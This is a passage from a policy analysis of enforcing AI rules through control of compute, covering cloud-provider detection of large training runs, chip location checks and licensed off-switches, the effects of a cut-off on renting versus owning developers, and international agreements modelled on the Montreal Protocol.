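It would then estimate how much computing the developer could have done. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a large training run might use 34 percent of that capacity. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the total is

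40,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

This is just over the threshold. (Heim and colleagues say that reaching it in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at the same utilisation, but by the chip's published speed about 38,000 are enough.)

The total computing power a developer uses is only an upper limit on what went into any one model, because the developer might have trained several small models or run models for users instead. The provider can often tell the difference without reading the customer's code or data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and sends a lot of data between them but little to the outside world. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software using such signals identified the type of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. However, the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, and nobody was trying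 to disguise them.

If the pattern looked like one large training run, the provider would ask to see the developer's approval for it and, if there was none, report the developer to the regulator. The regulator, which may have other evidence, would then decide whether to order the provider to close the account, stop the suspicious job or reduce the number of chips the developer can use. Stopping a training run need not destroy it, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from the latest one.

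Heim and colleagues call for a process of appeal and corrective action but do not design one. A workable suspension order would have to name the rule, summarise the evidence and say what would end the suspension, such as completing a safety test that the developer had skipped. An independent reviewer would have to decide within days, since a developer that serves customers on rented chips could lose those customers before an ordinary court heard the case.

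Restoring access also requires someone to keep the chips unrented during the suspension. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, reserving 40,000 chips would cost $1.92 million a day, or about $58 million over 30 days. Without a rule on who pays, the provider would probably rent the chips to someone else. The developer could then win its appeal and still wait months for equivalent capacity.

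Heim and colleagues found that American law at the time gave regulators no explicit authority to make a computing provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The powers regulators did have over foreign customers did not cover American developers.

### The proposal to bar foreign cloud accounts

The nearest existing proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024), is about hacking. It would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential for malicious use. The law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer Other Requirements for IaaS Providers* compared the proposal to the rules that financial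 companies follow.

The Commerce Department could also have imposed "special measures", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* describes as prohibitions or conditions on foreign customers and jurisdictions. For example, the department could have ordered every American provider to close the accounts of a hacking group that kept renting American servers, or restricted accounts from an entire country where many resellers served hackers.

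The special measures follow Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in 2001. It lets the Treasury find that a foreign bank or country is a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury's bureau FinCEN can then make American banks collect more information about the target or forbid them to hold correspondent accounts for it. The Treasury does not need a conviction or a court's permission first.

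FinCEN can badly damage a bank before such a ban takes effect. In February 2018 it proposed one against ABLV, then one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. An AI developer has no depositors, but its customers and investors might react similarly to a proposal to close its cloud accounts.

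Courts can provide some protection. In 2015 a federal judge suspended FinCEN's ban on FBME, a bank that did most of its business in Cyprus, because the agency had not shared enough of its unclassified evidence or properly considered milder measures. FinCEN issued a new rule with better reasons in 2016, and the court upheld it in 2017, after Cyprus had already closed FBME's main branch.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version of its cloud rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which removed the main basis for making providers report large training runs. The special measures rest on a separate order on malicious hacking, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, so the department could probably still revive them. It could then bar a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, which the remote-access rule does not cover.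 To do so, it would have to link the company or its country to malicious cyber activity, and a breach of an AI safety rule would not be enough.

### Chips that report their location

A government that wants to control chips after their sale first has to know where they are. The most practical method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that proves its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

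maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it can't be in China. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres away. A slow response is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider location checks one of the more effective ways to verify chip exports, though the checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). They suggest running the checks continuously and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong. This would suit the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has too little money and outdated technology. Inspectors can also be fooled. American prosecutors allege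 that smugglers staged non-working replica servers for an inspection after shipping the real ones to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, but says tamper-resistant versions built into the hardware need more research.

Nvidia already has software that can do much of this. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a free tool for data centre operators, who install a program that reports each chip's condition and location. At first operators could decline to use it, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it unlikely to stop smuggling. In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips.

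On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing about smuggling. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no deadline for compliance, and TechRadar found no stated penalty for refusing. Nvidia could presumably stop selling chips to a company that refused.

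Congress is close to making some kind of monitoring compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Accounts conflict on whether that version required location verification. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relying on a statement from the bill's supporters, said it did, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) said it did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. The Senate included the bill in its annual defence legislation, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

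By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to keep the bill in the final defence package, which neither chamber had yet passed. Eastland describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The wording may explain the earlier disagreement, since a company could comply by counting its chips instead of tracking them. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's new requirement makes that claim harder to defend, though it is much easier to get honest customers to report where their chips are than to catch dishonest ones.

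### Chips that stop without a licence

Detecting a chip in the wrong country does not disable it, so several researchers have proposed chips that run only while they hold a valid digital licence. When the licence expired, the chip would shut down or slow down until its owner obtained another, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "pause button" for chips that customers already have.

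Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that Nvidia might be able to add to existing H100s by updating their firmware, the basic software built into a chip. A regulator would issue a small signed file that allows one named chip to run for a fixed number of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which it works. The chip would check the signature, confirm that it had not used the file before, and count down the cycles as it worked. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under a week at about 1.7 billion cycles a second.

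Petrie estimated that a reasonably robust version would take about six months to develop. But owners of existing chips would have little reason to install an update that lets someone else disable their chips, so he suggests making the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Owners might save up licences before a dispute, so a regulator would have to issue them sparingly. Skilled attackers with physical access to a chip might also defeat a check that depends on a few components.

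His later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would build thousands of separate locks into every new chip. Each lock would control a small but essential operation and need its own fresh authorisation. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Ten thousand locks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100-sized chip. The locks would rely on authorisations expiring because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is disconnected from the internet.

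The regulator's signing key is a dangerous weakness outside the chip. Anyone who stole it could authorise any chip, and destroying every copy would stop all the chips. Petrie proposes keeping several backups, requiring several organisations to sign together, and making licences last for days so that a broken connection doesn't halt a data centre. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more doubtful about security features on the AI chip itself. Strengthening these features can delay the whole chip or reduce its performance, so manufacturers resist it. A hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained.

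As of late 2026, no major AI chip is known to use such a licence. Nvidia says its chips have no remote shutdown mechanism, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Fleet Intelligence can read information from a chip but not change how it works. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that had a government backdoor and turned out to have security flaws.

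Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because customers may not want chips that a foreign government can shut down. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained "back doors", citing American proposals for tracking chips and claims that remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. China offered no public proof, but its suspicion made the chip harder to sell there.

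Reber's security argument is a strong reason not to rush to add a hidden switch. It is weaker against a published design that outsiders have tested for years, since chips already rely on secret keys to reject false firmware. China's objection is harder to answer with better engineering, because even a perfectly secure licence is meant to leave a Chinese buyer dependent on whoever issues it.

### Renting and owning compared

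A simple calculation shows how much ownership protects a developer. Suppose three developers each use 100,000 H100s, as many as a leading competitor uses. One rents all of its chips, one owns half and one owns all. A cut-off ends their rentals and their supply of new chips and spare parts on the same day. They keep their electricity and installed software but find no substitutes for what they lost. They also lose 10 percent of their own chips to faults each year, slightly more than Meta's figures suggest.

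Meanwhile the competitor keeps growing. In their survey of AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled about every nine months since 2019. If the competitor's computing power grows at that rate, after *m* months it has the equivalent of

100,000 × 2^(*m*/9)

H100s, which is about 108,000 after one month and 252,000 after a year. The table shows what the three developers would have left:

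| Before the cut-off | Chips after one month | Share of competitor's computing power | Chips after one year | Share of competitor's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents all | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Owns half | 49,600 | 46% | 45,000 | 18% |
| Owns all | 99,100 | 92% | 90,000 | 36% |

The developer that rents all its computing power has to stop both research and service to customers on the first day of a cutoff. In the deterrence model, its monthly loss is very large from the start, so it would probably accept almost any demand it could meet, unless another provider could quickly replace the lost computing power (a short substitution time).

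The developer that owns half its chips can survive. If it had split its chips evenly between serving customers and training new models, it would have to either stop training to keep its service running, or lose customers to finish its next model. After a year, its remaining fleet would also be small compared with the competitor's, so it would have to use its chips far more efficiently to keep up.

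The cut-off would have little effect in the first month on the developer that owns all its infrastructure. It could finish a training run already in progress, so a cut-off meant to stop that run would fail. After a year, it would have only about a third of its competitor's computing power. Nearly all of that gap would come from not getting new chips, since even if none of its existing chips failed, it would have about 40 percent of its competitor's computing power.

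The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the competitor's computing power grew only 1.5 times in a year, the developer that owns all its chips would have 60 percent as much as the competitor. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four to five times a year. If the competitor's grew 4.5 times, the developer would have 20 percent as much. The calculation also ignores better algorithms, which would let the developer do more with its old chips, and the chance of finding new suppliers, as Huawei eventually did.

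Licensed chips would remove most of the protection that ownership gives. If every chip needed a new licence each week and the regulator stopped issuing them, all three developers would lose all their computing power within about a week, except for what any saved licences allowed.

### Mistakes, innocent customers and the power of providers

Even a fairly accurate test for forbidden training would flag many innocent customers. Suppose providers check 1,000 large customers, of whom ten are breaking a rule, and the test is right 95 percent of the time for both groups. It would catch nine or ten violators but flag about 50 of the 990 innocent customers, so more than four-fifths of those flagged would be innocent. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a 5 percent error rate may be far too high for reports to a regulator.

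Avellar and Grunewald propose investigating before acting, so that a flagged company is questioned first and reported only if its answer is unsatisfactory. This is realistic for a few dozen large companies. False identities are harder to deal with. A violator can rent computing power through a company with no obvious connection to it, and AI tools are making forged business documents more convincing. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking company filings for hidden owners before a sale, but such checks can't show who uses the chips a year later.

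Even a correctly identified violator may have thousands of innocent customers. If a hospital uses the developer's model to summarise patient records, closing the developer's account stops the hospital's work too. A regulator could reduce this harm by stopping only the training run. The computing provider can't reliably tell which model the developer is running without seeing its code, but it can limit how many chips the developer has and how fast they communicate. Serving users generally needs less communication between machines than training a large model does. The developer could still use the remaining computing power to improve its existing models a little, but that seems acceptable if it keeps hospitals online.

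Providers may also cut off more than the rules require. A cloud company might drop a developer that is only under investigation, much as small suppliers might drop the International Criminal Court. An order with a clear list of the services that may continue would help, especially if it protected the provider from penalties for continuing them.

Giving this role to compute providers would add to the power of a few very large companies, some of which compete with their own customers. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic while developing competing models. A provider might report a competitor too readily, or overlook violations by a developer it has invested in. Heim and colleagues worry mainly about the second risk, and suggest outside checks, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers.

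They are less cautious about letting providers enforce their own safety rules through their terms of service. OpenAI's dispute with Cursor shows the difficulty, because a company can have both a reasonable complaint and a commercial motive. Requiring a regulator's order before a provider suspends a developer on safety grounds would reduce the risk but slow the response to a real emergency. A provider could reasonably keep the power to act alone for a few hours if, say, a customer's system was attacking other computers.

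Some developers will try to avoid the checks by splitting their work among several providers or moving it to countries with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting is difficult at the largest scale. If the threshold is just above today's largest training runs and the next generation needs ten times as much computing power, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. That would be slow, and hard to hide if the providers shared information. The argument weakens as more companies build large data centres and as developers learn to train models across distant sites. Moving abroad is the more serious problem, because a regulator in one country can't order a provider in another to share its records or close an account.

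The plan is least effective against developers that own their data centres. Google, Meta and xAI all operate large ones, so there may be no independent provider to report a violation or carry out a suspension. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal use, with inspections by the regulator where necessary. A government could also order a company under its jurisdiction to stop, with fines or criminal charges if it refused. It could have the data centre's electricity disconnected, though this would also stop every other service in the building.

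A government has fewer options against a foreign developer that owns its chips. It can stop new supplies and repairs, which would have hardly any effect in the first month but a large one over a year. Even Google, which designs its own AI chips, relies on TSMC to make them. A developer that expects a cut-off can stockpile chips and parts, as Huawei did in 2020, so a long public debate about restrictions may make them less effective.

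## Enforcing an international AI agreement by denying chips and cloud services

A regulator's order to a compute provider has no force in other countries. Several researchers have therefore proposed that governments agree on common rules for AI and deny chips, cloud services or export markets to countries that don't follow them. No such agreement exists. The United States and China started a formal dialogue on AI in 2026 but have announced no penalties.

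### Three proposals

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, much as the FATF assesses countries. Each country's regulator would supervise its developers, which would make it easier to protect the developers' secrets. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose production used AI from an uncertified country at any stage. They could also refuse to export chips to uncertified countries.

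Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from an uncertified one would risk its own certificate. Governments usually have to coordinate to punish a violator, and each is tempted to leave the cost to the others. Under this rule, they would have to coordinate to avoid punishing it. The rule might work well against a small economy, but if the uncertified country were China, a dozen others might prefer to lose their certificates together rather than stop buying from it.

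*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of countries that would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with poorer members, and coordinate export controls on chips and possibly on cloud computing. The United States and its democratic allies, which control the supply of chips and contribute more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value, would form the core of the group, and most other countries could join. The group could expel a member that did not comply, and that member would lose access to advanced chips and AI software.

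The shared benefits are meant to persuade poorer countries to accept the rules, but O'Keefe warns that a country could collect chips and model weights and then leave the agreement. Rented computing power would be safer to share, because the group could stop providing it.

The strictest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared and monitored building.

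These limits fit together. At half its top speed for 8-bit numbers, a cluster of 16 H100s performs

16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

It would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model without approval, but would take far longer to train a banned one. By comparison, the American remote-access rule lets Chinese companies use up to 757 H100s in a foreign data centre without a licence.

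| Proposal | Who judges | What members withhold | From whom | How access returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A new international organisation | Import markets, and optionally chips | Uncertified countries | By gaining certification |
| O'Keefe | Expert inspectors and other members | Advanced chips and AI software, possibly cloud computing | Non-members and expelled members | Non-members can join, but expelled members have no stated way back |
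| Scher and colleagues | A technical body under a US–China council | Chips and chip-making machines | Non-members | By joining and accepting monitoring |

Under the third proposal, companies from non-member countries could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, although Scher and colleagues say that members could ban this too. Members could normally buy chips from one another. Sales of chip-making machines would need the council's unanimous consent even between members, because a country could build factories, leave the agreement, and keep making chips for much longer than the few years that a purchased chip stays useful.

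Scher and colleagues propose other measures besides denying chips. The technical body could order a pause in a training run, and operators would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Against a country that kept working towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work.

### What the US–China talks say about enforcement

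In late September 2026, after weeks of calls by prominent figures for stricter AI regulation, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The passages from both governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention inspections, penalties or limits on AI development.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the US and China to notify each other of incidents but not to agree on comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which were serious enough to report to each other.

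On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

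Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The broader agreement in the headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is unconfirmed.

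The incident channel could later help with enforcement, since a government has to learn of a violation before it can respond. But so far, neither government has accepted a limit on AI development that the other could enforce.

### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The closest treaty precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, whose members refused to trade ozone-depleting substances with non-members. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and for cleaning electronics. *Article 4* of the original text, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to stop importing the substances from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to list products that contained the substances and, unless they objected to the list, stop importing those products from non-members. From 1993 they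 could no longer export the main substances to non-members.

The ban was meant to bring countries into the treaty and to stop production from moving to countries outside it. Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules, reports that negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

In 1990, a developing country that imported CFCs and exported refrigerators to Europe stood to lose both its supplier and its customers if it stayed out of the treaty. By joining, it could get ten extra years to phase out CFCs and, soon afterwards, money from a new international fund to help pay for the change.

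By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, according to a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and every UN member eventually joined. The trade ban doesn't fully explain this. China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed to create the fund, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. The ban probably mattered more to South Korea, which depended heavily on manufactured exports and joined in 1992.

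The members could also exempt a non-member from the ban if it submitted data showing that it kept to the treaty's limits. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* lists such cases, including Colombia's, which the members considered in 1992.

Members also restricted trade by a large member that missed its deadline. When Russia could not stop making CFCs by 1996, the others limited where it could export them, while foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Russia ended production in 2000, but the donors' funding makes it hard to tell how much the trade limits contributed.

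### How chips differ from CFCs

The supply of advanced chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of CFCs was. Nvidia dominates chip design, and Scher and colleagues also point to TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and to the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce them. If the governments with authority over these companies acted together, an outsider would struggle to get leading chips in large numbers.

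However, the comparison fails when an excluded country finds a substitute. Replacing CFCs with a refrigerant harmless to the ozone layer served the treaty's purpose whether or not the country joined, but a country that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own can train the models that an AI agreement forbids.

Import bans would also be harder to enforce. A customs inspector can test whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' import ban would face the same problem, because nobody can tell by examining a car whether its engineers designed it with a forbidden model. Governments could check company records, but restricting chip exports would probably be easier.

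Chips also differ from CFCs in how many harmless uses they have. A chip that can help train a dangerous model can also help a hospital read scans. O'Keefe makes a similar point about comparing chips with enriched uranium. Denying chips to a whole country would hurt many people who have nothing to do with advanced AI development, which could make other governments reluctant to take part.

### When the violator controls the chips

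If the United States trained a model that an international agreement forbids, the other members would have to withhold chips and cloud services whose supply is mostly controlled by US companies and export rules. Expelling the United States from O'Keefe's group might hurt the other members more than it hurt the United States. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check powerful members' "unilateral impulses", but the United States could ignore those procedures and leave.

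The United States depends on other countries for AI chips. The Dutch government could stop ASML from supplying American chip factories, and Taiwan could stop TSMC from delivering Nvidia's chips. But either measure would take months to hurt American developers that already own their chips. Taiwan also relies on American weapons to deter China, and ASML relies on American parts for its most advanced machines. Neither government would risk losing these supplies unless it considered the forbidden model a greater danger.

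Scher and colleagues give both the United States and China a veto. The council generally needs consensus, so either country could block a penalty against itself. But any training run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. Requiring permission to proceed makes the veto restrain violators instead of protecting them from punishment. The Iran nuclear agreement's procedure for restoring UN sanctions worked on the same principle.

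If chips needed a new digital licence every week, signed by both governments, either government could stop the other's chips by not signing. Each would have to trust the system enough to let a rival switch off its data centres, and neither seems close to accepting that.

A country could still expel the inspectors and start training on chips it controlled. The main deterrent would be that the other country could do the same. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. With a lead that small, the United States could not expect to break an agreement and stay far ahead for long. The deterrent would be weaker for a country with a lead of several years.

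### Retaliation through rare earths

China can also put pressure on the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week.

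The United States had no quick substitute, because refineries and magnet factories take years to build. In July 2025 its Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, which runs the country's only large rare earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years.

China's next step resembled American chip controls. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the United States extended the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates, China announced controls on five more rare earths. It also planned to require a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Three weeks later the two governments agreed to suspend the October measures and the American affiliates rule.

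China kept its April controls but issued more licences. In November 2026, rare earth shipments were still far below their earlier level, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). China had therefore gained relief from an American restriction without fully restoring the supplies it had cut. Also in November, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new remote-access rule, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

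The prospect of retaliation can weaken a threat even if the target never retaliates. In the first example of the deterrence model, the company obeyed because its expected loss from a cut-off, $100 million, exceeded the $90 million it would gain by breaking the rule. If the enforcer's fear of retaliation lowered the chance of a cut-off from 50 to 40 percent, the expected loss would fall to $80 million and the company would break the rule.

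A group of countries could prepare for Chinese retaliation by stockpiling rare earths and promising to share them with any member China targeted. This would help for a while, but China could keep its restrictions in place after the stockpile ran out. China's ability to retaliate would be more useful in an agreement that included both China and the United States. China could then punish an American violation by restricting rare earths, which would be less dangerous than starting a forbidden training run of its own.

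### Controls used for national advantage

American chip policy gives other countries little reason to believe that following a rule will preserve their access to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule favoured close American allies, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) also discusses chips as leverage in deals with individual countries. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. A country outside that club might never qualify for access, however carefully it regulated AI.

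Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times. In November he suggested that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, Head Topics reports. A government can reasonably want to stay ahead of a rival, but a chip's age has nothing to do with whether its buyer follows safety rules.

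An agreement would be more credible if it separated these purposes. Members could promise chips to any country that met a published standard and let an international body decide who had met it. The United States could keep separate controls on military grounds. But if those controls still covered every Chinese company, the promise would be worthless to China, whose cooperation would matter most.

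### How long the threat would last

China's own chips are still too few and too weak to replace Nvidia's, but that may change. O'Keefe acknowledges that his plan would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside the group. China could then also supply countries the group had expelled.

Better algorithms would weaken the threat even if China's factories made no progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A training run that needs *C* operations today would need

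*C* ÷ 3^*t*

after *t* years. If this continued for three years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^22, so 1,000 chips could do work that now needs 27,000. Smuggled or home-made chips would become correspondingly more useful. For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, although they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

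Restricting chip-making machines could make the threat last longer, since a country that designs its own chips would still need the machines to produce them. But it would give China even more reason to build its own machines. The United States and its allies might gain more by offering China chips, while it still needs them, in return for joining an agreement. That offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve, and Beijing has already discouraged its companies from buying some American chips.

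### One state, a coalition or an international body

The United States can act fastest on its own. The remote-access rule it announced on 16 November 2026 took effect three days later. But it can reverse such a rule just as quickly for reasons unrelated to AI safety, and it can't be relied on to enforce an agreement against itself.

A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would control more of the supply chain, leaving a target with fewer alternatives. But the coalition would act more slowly and have more borders to police. O'Keefe compares his group with COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly broke COCOM's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers.

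An international body could judge violations more impartially than either, especially if it used published standards and heard the accused country before deciding. But it would own no chip factories, so it would have to rely on governments to carry out its decisions. It would also need a way to include Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

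The most workable arrangement is probably for an international body to judge compliance and a coalition to withhold chips from countries that don't comply. The United States might be fairly willing to deny chips to a rival when the body told it to, but it would find it much harder to accept a decision that the rival had complied and should regain access.
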